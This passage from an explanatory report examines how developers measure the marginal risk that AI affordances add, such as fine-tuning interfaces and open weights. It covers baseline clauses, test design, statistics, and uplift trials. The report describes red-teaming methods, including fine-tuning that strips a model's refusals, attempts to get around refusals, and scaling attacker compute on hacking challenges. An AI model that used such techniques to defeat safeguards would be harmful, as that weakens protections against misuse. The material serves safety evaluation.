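| Meta | February 2025 | What would happen without this particular model | The model is "critical" only if the harm would not otherwise occur |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | The overall risk assessment considers what the model adds |
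| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The threshold requires a material uplift beyond them |

Anthropic's approach has changed most. Its May 2025 policy said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to bring its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. This description omits the May 2025 exception, so the change was less abrupt than it suggests.

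OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, establish that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

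Google's wording became looser in one respect. The Frontier Model Forum quotes an earlier version, which said Google might adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The September 2025 text compares the model with public models that have weaker security, and the passage that Williams and colleagues reproduce does not include the condition about severe risks.

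Meta's test has a problem when several models can each enable the same harm. If either of two models is enough for an attack, removing only one would not prevent it, so neither is critical under the test. Williams and colleagues give a similar example from liability law. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each company can argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

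All these clauses concern whole models, but the choice of baseline would matter just as much for an affordance. Under Microsoft's wording, the uplift from the fine-tuning interface would be 12 points. Under Amazon's, it could be anywhere from 12 to almost 38, depending on whether "existing tools" means open-weight models or just internet search. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to allow comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to secure its own, but it is less clear whether companies may do the same for risks such as misuse.

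### How small increases add up

A baseline that rises with the available technology can hide a large increase in risk, even if each developer keeps a running total of the access it has granted, because that total leaves out what other companies add. Suppose ten new models or permissions become available to attackers one after another, each raising the chance of a successful attack by 3 points. Each developer compares its own product with what was available the day before, finds an uplift of 3 points and calls it small. After ten steps, the chance of success has risen from 10% to 40%. Measured against the original 10%, the reported uplift would have been 3 points after the first step, 6 after the second and 30 after the tenth.

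No developer in this example has made an error or lied, and none needs to have caused most of the increase. Five companies taking two steps each would produce the same result as one company taking ten. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives this build-up as the main argument against moving to "post-AI" baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. A "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would still show the total increase.

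Risk eventually grows faster if companies define a small step as a percentage of the existing risk. Ten increases of 15% also take the chance of success from 10% to about 40%, but twenty would multiply expected harm by about 16, whereas twenty steps of 3 points would multiply it by 7. Using existing models as a baseline could therefore lead to the exponential growth in risk that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns about. The paper argues that developers of open-weight models in particular should not justify a release by comparing it with their previous one.

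Open and closed developers can also raise each other's baselines. Microsoft's framework considers open-weight models when it assesses closed ones, while the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing open releases with closed models and applying lighter measures to those well below the frontier. Each comparison is reasonable alone, but together they let a closed developer cite the latest open release to justify its own model, and the next open developer cite that closed model in turn. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a related danger, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

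Some critics go further and reject any use of marginal risk to justify dangerous activity. They argue that if a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory does not make the first one's conduct acceptable. People don't normally accept "others are doing it too" as an excuse for endangering lives. Williams and colleagues find it similarly hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. Reasoning from marginal risk also discourages cooperation, since each developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed when all of them could agree to stop.

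Other industries do use relative standards, however. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This works well because the comparison is with good existing practice, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. If an AI model is compared with the most dangerous one available, the standard falls whenever a more dangerous model becomes available. The critics have shown that marginal risk is a bad test of whether a level of risk is acceptable, but it can still be useful for predicting what a decision will change.

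Suppose attackers already succeed 30% of the time with an open model, and the interface would raise that to 42%. The marginal risk is the 12-point increase, which the developer can prevent by withholding the interface. Withholding it cannot bring the rate below 30%, even if 30% is unacceptable. The absolute risk is the full 42%, which governments, defenders and the industry have to deal with, including through limits on future open releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that traditional risk management looks at the level of risk before and after protective measures, which keeps the total visible. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

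This defence of marginal risk is weaker when a decision also changes the next developer's baseline. An open release changes it immediately because everyone can then use the model. The interface for 50 research groups would not change it as long as the fine-tuned copies stayed on the developer's servers and nobody distilled them into a model that others could download. If the interface became a standard product, it would enter other companies' baselines too, and the risk added by their next decisions would look smaller.

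## Tests with and without the affordance

The 42% and 30% in the running example would have to come from an experiment. A developer can't stage real intrusions, so its testers give AI systems a set of safe tasks, vary the access, and compare how many tasks the systems complete. These tests measure what a model can do with little human help. Measuring how much a person achieves with the model requires trials with human participants.

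### The basic experiment

The tester should write down a threat scenario before running any tests, because it is tempting to adjust the scenario once the results are in. The scenario covers who the attackers are, what they want, how much skill, money and time they have, and whether they can try again after a failure. In the example, someone with the login of one of the 50 research groups wants to break into a company's network.

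The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for steps of the attack. They should cover the steps where attackers usually fail, since help with steps they already manage changes little. In cybersecurity, testers can draw on existing capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, where the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. A script can check the flag, so scoring is quick and objective. In biology, testers often rely on written questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, but a good answer doesn't show that anyone could carry out the work.

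The tester then runs the same tasks in three arms, the conditions that the experiment compares. The invented example uses 200 tasks.

| Arm | Preparation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Default access to the closed model | Careful prompts and attempts to get around refusals | 20 (10%) |
| Best open alternative | Refusals removed, fine-tuning, careful prompts | 60 (30%) |
| Closed model with the fine-tuning interface | Fine-tuning through the interface, careful prompts | 84 (42%) |

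All three arms use the same tools and surrounding software. Default access and the interface differ only in the permission to fine-tune, so comparing them shows the effect of that permission on the closed model. The open model does better than default access, so it is the baseline for the marginal uplift, which is 12 points.

The arms must also have equal budgets. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the computing power attackers use beforehand to improve their system from what they use during the attack. An arm that gets more of either has an unfair advantage. The tester must also decide whether to match tokens or money, since token prices vary between models.

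A fourth arm can show why an affordance helps. Suppose the developer also tests a helpful-only version of the closed model, with the usual filters on, and it solves 80 tasks. Then most of the fine-tuning interface's effect probably comes from reducing refusals, and the developer could prevent much of it by screening the training data that users upload. If the helpful-only version solved only 30, fine-tuning would be adding skill, which is harder to screen for because the training examples may look like ordinary security work.

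### How the comparison goes wrong

Using identical settings for every model does not ensure equal elicitation, because settings that suit the closed model may suit the open one badly. The tester should instead try about as many settings on each. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps and algorithm, and that the choice of training data has a large effect. There is no agreed way to tell when the search for settings has gone far enough. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

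Testers should also put effort into the default arm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A tester who tries only a few obvious prompts on the closed model will underestimate what ordinary access allows and attribute the difference to the affordance.

Tasks can be too easy or too hard to reveal a difference. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, so it could not tell how quickly their reliability would fall on longer ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, tested several models on five simulated networks. Without hints, every model scored zero, so the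 results don't show which model would do better on slightly easier networks.

The mix of tasks affects the size of the gap even when the models stay the same. If the tester in the running example added 100 easy tasks that both the open model and the interface solved, the scores would become 160 and 184 out of 300, and the gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 8. A developer that wanted a small gap could get one this way without falsifying anything, which is another reason to choose the tasks in advance.

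Leaked answers can bias the estimate in either direction. If the interface's training examples overlap with the test tasks and the open model's do not, the leak inflates the uplift. If the answers have leaked to every arm, all scores rise towards 100% and a real difference may disappear. Wallace and colleagues gave their model a web browser for CTF challenges, many of which have published solutions. They used another model, o3, to list the websites that carried solutions or source code, and blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained the flag or, in most cases, the challenge's name. They trained on the easier challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

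Testers can also mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. After training that removed the refusals and improved its biology skills, it scored above the human expert baseline on the same questions. Testers avoid this mistake in the open arm by removing the refusals first. In the default arm, if the model still refuses after serious attempts to get around the refusal, that counts as a real failure, because an attacker would face the same refusal. Testers should therefore record refusals separately from wrong answers.

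### How certain the 12 points are

The totals for the two leading arms don't show how many tasks both arms solved. In the invented test, there were 50 such tasks out of 200.

| | Open model solved | Open model failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface solved | 50 | 34 | 84 |
| Interface failed | 10 | 106 | 116 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true gap.

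The simplest calculation treats the arms as independent, as if each had attempted different tasks. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is then

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.048

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.3 points, so the interval runs from 2.7 to 21.3 points.

But both arms attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. If their results were unrelated, they would both have solved about 25 tasks, not 50. A paired analysis uses this by comparing the arms task by task. Only the 44 tasks on which they differ (the discordant tasks) contribute to the gap, with 34 in favour of the interface and 10 in favour of the open model. The standard error becomes

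√(34 + 10 − (34 − 10)² / 200) / 200 = 0.032

The margin of error falls to 6.3 points, so the interval now runs from 5.7 to 18.3 points. At $20,000 per point, that is roughly $114,000 to $366,000 of added harm per attempt. If the arms were equally good, the 44 tasks should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 34 to 10 would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000.

Testers should publish the four inner numbers of the table, because readers can't reconstruct the paired interval from 42% and 30% alone.

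A developer deciding whether to grant the interface should pay particular attention to the upper end of the interval. If the test had found a gap of 3 points with the same margin, the interval would run from about −3 to 9. A summary might then report "no significant difference", although an uplift of 9 points would still be consistent with the data. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 880 tasks in a paired test, or about 1,940 in each arm if the arms had separate tasks.

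A language model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and averaging five runs per task removes much of that noise. But five runs on each of 200 tasks provide less information than one run on each of 1,000 tasks, because runs of the same task share whatever makes it easy or hard. The tester should average the runs for each task first, then calculate the confidence interval from the 200 differences between the averages with and without the affordance.

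An attacker with the interface would still have the open model, which was the only one to solve ten of the tasks. An attacker who used both models and could tell which one had worked would solve 94 tasks, or 47%. But this allows two attempts at each task while the baseline gets one, so a fair test of the combination would give the open model a second attempt too. The running example keeps its earlier assumption that combining the models adds nothing.

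None of these intervals accounts for errors in the design. In the earlier case where engineers spent only an afternoon on the open model, the estimate was off by 10 points, more than the margin of the paired interval. Adding more tasks would have narrowed the interval without correcting that error.

Inferring attack success from task results also adds uncertainty. The example treats the share of tasks solved as the chance that an attack succeeds, which is reasonable only if each task resembles a whole intrusion. If each task instead represents one step, and an attack needs three independent steps in a row, the chance of success is 0.42³, or 7.4%, with the affordance and 0.30³, or 2.7%, without it. The uplift falls from 12 percentage points to 4.7, while the ratio between the two arms rises from 1.4 to 2.7.

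### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company studied what a determined attacker could do with the model's weights. Access to the weights is the largest affordance possible. The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own training system.

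They first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions drawn from public, internal and new datasets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 CTF challenges, giving it access to a browser and a terminal.

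The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see what browsing could add to an open model. The closed comparison model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, that level means real help for novices in creating known threats. For biology, they used a helpful-only o3 to approximate what attackers might get by circumventing its safeguards. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

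In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. Compared with the three open models, it scored about the same as Kimi K2 on one test, slightly higher than DeepSeek on another, and within the noise of all three on a third. The fourth test was a set of new troubleshooting questions that experts wrote from procedures they had used themselves. Both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss clearly beat the open models on it.

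SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. That lead is small, since 5 points is about five questions on one test of 101 questions and three or four on another of 70. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and either model might have narrowed the gap further.

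Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level CTF challenges slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of the model scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to several causes. Most of the gains in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped with hacking. The original model never refused the cyber tasks. The fine-tuned one didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures involved weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools and persisting, in which gpt-oss had already been trained extensively. Other methods, including training on another model's successful attempts and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

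They also estimated how far persistence alone could take an attacker. To do this, they fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges solved in at least one of k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on the first attempt, and α accounts for later attempts repeating the mistakes of earlier ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If p were 20%, for example, reaching a 75% chance of success would take 7 attempts with α at 1 and 39 with α at 0.5. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate, and small errors in α would change it greatly. They add that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

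Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning on the rival open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, which is the main flaw in the comparison. They say that they therefore underestimate what those models could do at worst, and this exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss. If equal training had raised DeepSeek's average by 3 points, for example, the lead would have been between 0 and 2. Because this bias overstates the risk added by the release, it makes OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk more credible.

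Other limitations work in the opposite direction. The specialist datasets were small, the software around the model was simple, and Wallace and colleagues did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training, so a better attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expect most differences in set-up to have favoured their model, which is plausible given how much more work it received. However, the study can't show that the two kinds of error cancel out.

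An untuned baseline would distort a test of the 50-group interface more, because the tester would attribute the general benefits of fine-tuning to the interface. A tester today would also need to include newer rival models. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 model beats some leading closed models at rebuilding software from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

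### Changing the attacker's compute budget

Wallace and colleagues assumed a rich attacker. Wei and colleagues studied a poor one, with 8 hours on an H100 (a high-end AI chip), which cost less than $36. They started with an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and allowed no outside help. The attacker could improve the system in five ways:

- make repeated attempts at the same challenge;
- allow more steps within each attempt;
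- have the model revise its instructions after a failure;
- train the model on its own successful attempts;
- have the model redesign the workflow around itself.

The main test used 36 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from a competition for high-school students. The unimproved system solved 58% of them on a single attempt. Revising the instructions helped most, raising performance within the budget by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which implies a score above 81%. Allowing more attempts or steps also helped a lot.

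With 36 challenges, each one is worth almost 3 points, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The comparison also sets success in any of several attempts against success in one. Wei and colleagues measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A system that solves a challenge in 3 of 12 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@3 of 62%, without any improvement in skill.

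Whether the attacker can use those extra attempts depends on the target. Someone analysing a copy of a program can start again as often as they like, but someone guessing passwords on a live server may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found much of the potential for improvement in settings where the attacker can retry freely, and they recommend assessing the two kinds of setting separately. The threat scenario must therefore state whether the attacker can retry.

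The contrast with gpt-oss, whose cybersecurity performance barely improved with far more computing power, is smaller than it looks. Wallace and colleagues already allowed 12 attempts per challenge when scoring the CTFs, so their starting point included much of the gain that Wei and colleagues measured. They also used harder challenges and a model that had already been trained extensively to use tools.

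Wei and colleagues' least demanding methods need no access to a model's weights. Anyone who can send prompts can try again or revise the instructions, so a test of the interface should use these methods in all three arms. Otherwise, the estimated effect of fine-tuning may include gains that users could have achieved by retrying or revising their prompts.

Fine-tuning can be a disadvantage when the attacker has many attempts. Wei and colleagues trained their model on just 33 of its own successful attempts. Five passes through this data improved its results on new challenges. After ten passes, it did better on the first attempt at the challenges used for training, but its solutions became less varied and it did worse when allowed many attempts. The fine-tuned model could therefore appear more dangerous than the original in a test with one attempt per task, but less dangerous in a test with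 ten.

The number of attempts would also change the uplift in the running example. The table assumes, unrealistically, that all tasks are equally hard and all attempts are independent.

| Attempts per task | Interface | Open model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 30% | 12 points |
| 3 | 80% | 66% | 15 points |
| 10 | 99.6% | 97.2% | 2 points |

With real models, attackers can't complete some tasks however many times they try, so the gap might not close. But even this simple case shows that a measurement at a single budget can't support a general claim about uplift.

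Testers can get results for many budgets from one set of long runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares AI agents for attack and defence, counts a challenge as solved at a given budget only if the model spent no more than that on it. Varying the limit gives a curve of success against cost, and on the offensive challenges success rose steadily with spending. A model that knew it had little to spend might work differently, so a few runs with a low limit actually imposed are a useful check.

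The highest budget should be large, because low limits hide some abilities. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when a model could use 10 million tokens or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled human about 40 minutes. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens extended this to about 4 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. A test that gives both arms the same small budget can therefore be misleading. If the closed model is newer than the open one, as it often will be, a low limit probably understates the interface's uplift for well-funded attackers.

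More computing power helps much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) ran six models on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity, with the same software and budgets. Raising the budget far above the usual level added about 12 points on difficult mathematics problems, though the gain varied widely between models. It added only 0.3 points on a set of software engineering tasks whose usual budget was already large. A tester can stop raising the budget once scores in all arms have levelled off, or report that they were still rising.

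### Switching one thing on and off

The same experiment includes a clean on–off test of feedback, which is not an access permission. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, telling them either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On the software engineering tasks, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to the final success rate on the other three sets.

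The test probably understates the value of feedback. It gave a run credit for any correct answer, even one the model later abandoned, but a real user without feedback wouldn't know which answer to keep. The result also shows how much the effect of one change can depend on the tasks. A developer that measured a fine-tuning interface only on CTF challenges would have little basis for estimating its uplift in biology.

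Tests of open-weight releases under fine-tuning remain uncommon. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found such a test only for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has since fine-tuned its open-weight model Inkling to bring out its worst-case abilities. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Thinking Machines also considered whether the model's ability to handle several kinds of media, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores left out.

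For closed models, the nearest equivalent is for the developer to reassess a model after changing one thing about it. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a new version of Muse Spark, called Contemplating. Meta found that its existing safeguards were still adequate, based partly on the model's high refusal rates on hazardous chemistry and biology. These rates are relevant to a version that ordinary users reach through Meta's own product. They would be much weaker evidence for a fine-tuning interface, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. The developer would have to measure refusal rates again after users had trained their copies.

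## Trials with human participants

An attacker has to ask a model useful questions, notice its mistakes and carry out the work. Automated tests don't measure these abilities, so researchers run uplift trials, in which they randomly assign people to different tools, give everyone the same tasks and compare what they achieve.

### From a model's score to a person's success

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A beginner using o3 would not necessarily do as well. Experts write these questions in technical terms, but a beginner may not know what to ask or which part of an answer is wrong. In the September 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge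 the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and a trained eye, which are hard to learn from text.

A benchmark score can also understate what a person could do with the help of models. Many biology benchmarks give the model a single attempt at each question, but a person can spend days with several models, check one against another and try out their advice.

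The uplift from an affordance depends on how these effects change the gap between two tools. In the running example, the automated success rate was 42% with the fine-tuning interface and 30% with the open model, a gap of 12 points. If people succeeded half as often with either tool, the rates would be 21% and 15%, and the uplift would be 6 points. The uplift might be zero if people could download a ready-made open model but struggled to choose training examples for the interface. The example has no human trial, so its estimate stays at 12 points.

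### How an uplift trial works

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The organisers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that incentives may strongly affect participants' performance. It also lists ways in which people who are supposed to work without AI can still be exposed to it.

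The trial gave one group of 76 participants access to the internet, and another group of 77 access to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician assigned them at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in results too large to be chance is probably due to model access.

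That reasoning fails if the internet group also uses AI. Search engines now include AI answers, and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home or swap tips with the other group. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools and messaging on the study's devices and network, and the two groups worked in separate spaces. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change any conclusions.

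Participants inevitably know which tools they have, but a trial can hide this from the assessors who judge their work. In this trial, participants submitted samples under secret codes, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before the assessors saw them. This prevents assessors from judging one group more leniently.

Before a trial starts, organisers should also choose its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge it. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and emphasise whichever differed. Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production by a factor of five, because they had supplied too little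 material for the original target. They made this change before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen it to favour one.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Any time limit affects the result. With more time, the internet group might have caught up, or more people with AI might have finished.

### What Hong and colleagues found

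Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With 6.6% as the baseline, that corresponds to a success rate with AI of between about 1.6% and 17%. The trial therefore can't show that the models made no difference to the core sequence, but it does make a very large rise unlikely, such as the one of more than 20 percentage points that the researchers had planned for.

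Some intermediate results suggested that AI helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but because this analysis excluded people after random assignment, the groups may no longer be alike. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

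Models helped less with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in an analysis they had not planned before seeing the data. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If their statistical model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that range and an 85.5% chance of being above 1. The results are compatible with AI modestly hindering novices, having no effect, or more than doubling their chance of success. A threefold improvement on a typical task is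 unlikely, at least for these novices and these models.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figure as a worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and a more practised user might have got more out of them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more were no more successful in cell culture. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and treated the tasks as separate exercises, which made the work easier than a real attempt. Novices working alone may therefore succeed less often than the trial's participants did, even if newer models would produce a higher ratio.

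The trial also does not show how much AI helps people who already have training. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, who are very different from these students.

### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. At the low success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

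Suppose AI really doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. To have 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a trial would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317

people in each arm. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The total of 634 is more than four times the number that Hong and colleagues recruited.

The size of the effect matters so much because the formula divides by its square. The table uses the same baseline, level and power.

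| Success with AI | Ratio to the 6.6% baseline | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 26.4% | 4 | 51 |
| 19.8% | 3 | 99 |
| 13.2% | 2 | 317 |
| 9.9% | 1.5 | 1,086 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the required sample size further, from 317 to about 540.

The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. Most of the costs are fixed, so a trial with 634 people would probably cost less than the nearly $8 million you get by scaling in proportion to the number of participants. METR considers skilled staff, especially for operations, a bigger obstacle than money.

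*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that trials should describe in detail how AI changes people's work rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision. Such detail is useful, as the finding about wrong DNA sequences shows. But a developer considering whether to grant an affordance does face such a decision, and needs at least a rough estimate of the effect's size.

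### Computer-based trials and developers' own trials

Trials on written or computer-based tasks are cheaper and have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

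The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and only the other 47, who did the programming tasks, stayed in one group throughout. A few participants found some of the public test questions online. Still, these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

Both trials used models from about the same period, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The novices' accuracy on computer tasks rose about fourfold, while the estimated gain on a typical laboratory task was about 1.4-fold. The two ratios measure different things in different people, but the contrast suggests that a large gain in answering questions may bring only a small gain in laboratory work.

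However, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. AISI also reported that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' results, since some of their novices also succeeded with AI. But measuring uplift requires knowing how many would have succeeded without AI.

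Developers' own trials have been small. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had the model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4.

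Anthropic ran a larger comparison on a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. It asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA within 16 hours. Graders counted how many of 18 critical failures, each enough to ruin the work, appeared in each procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had a helpful-only Mythos Preview. The average was 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and both averages were well above the 1.8 failures that Anthropic had set as the threshold for a notable result.

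Results from such small groups are also unreliable. For example, an earlier group of ten using Opus 4.5, an older model, averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the group with Opus 4.6. The earlier group also had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours. Anthropic's description doesn't mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill too.

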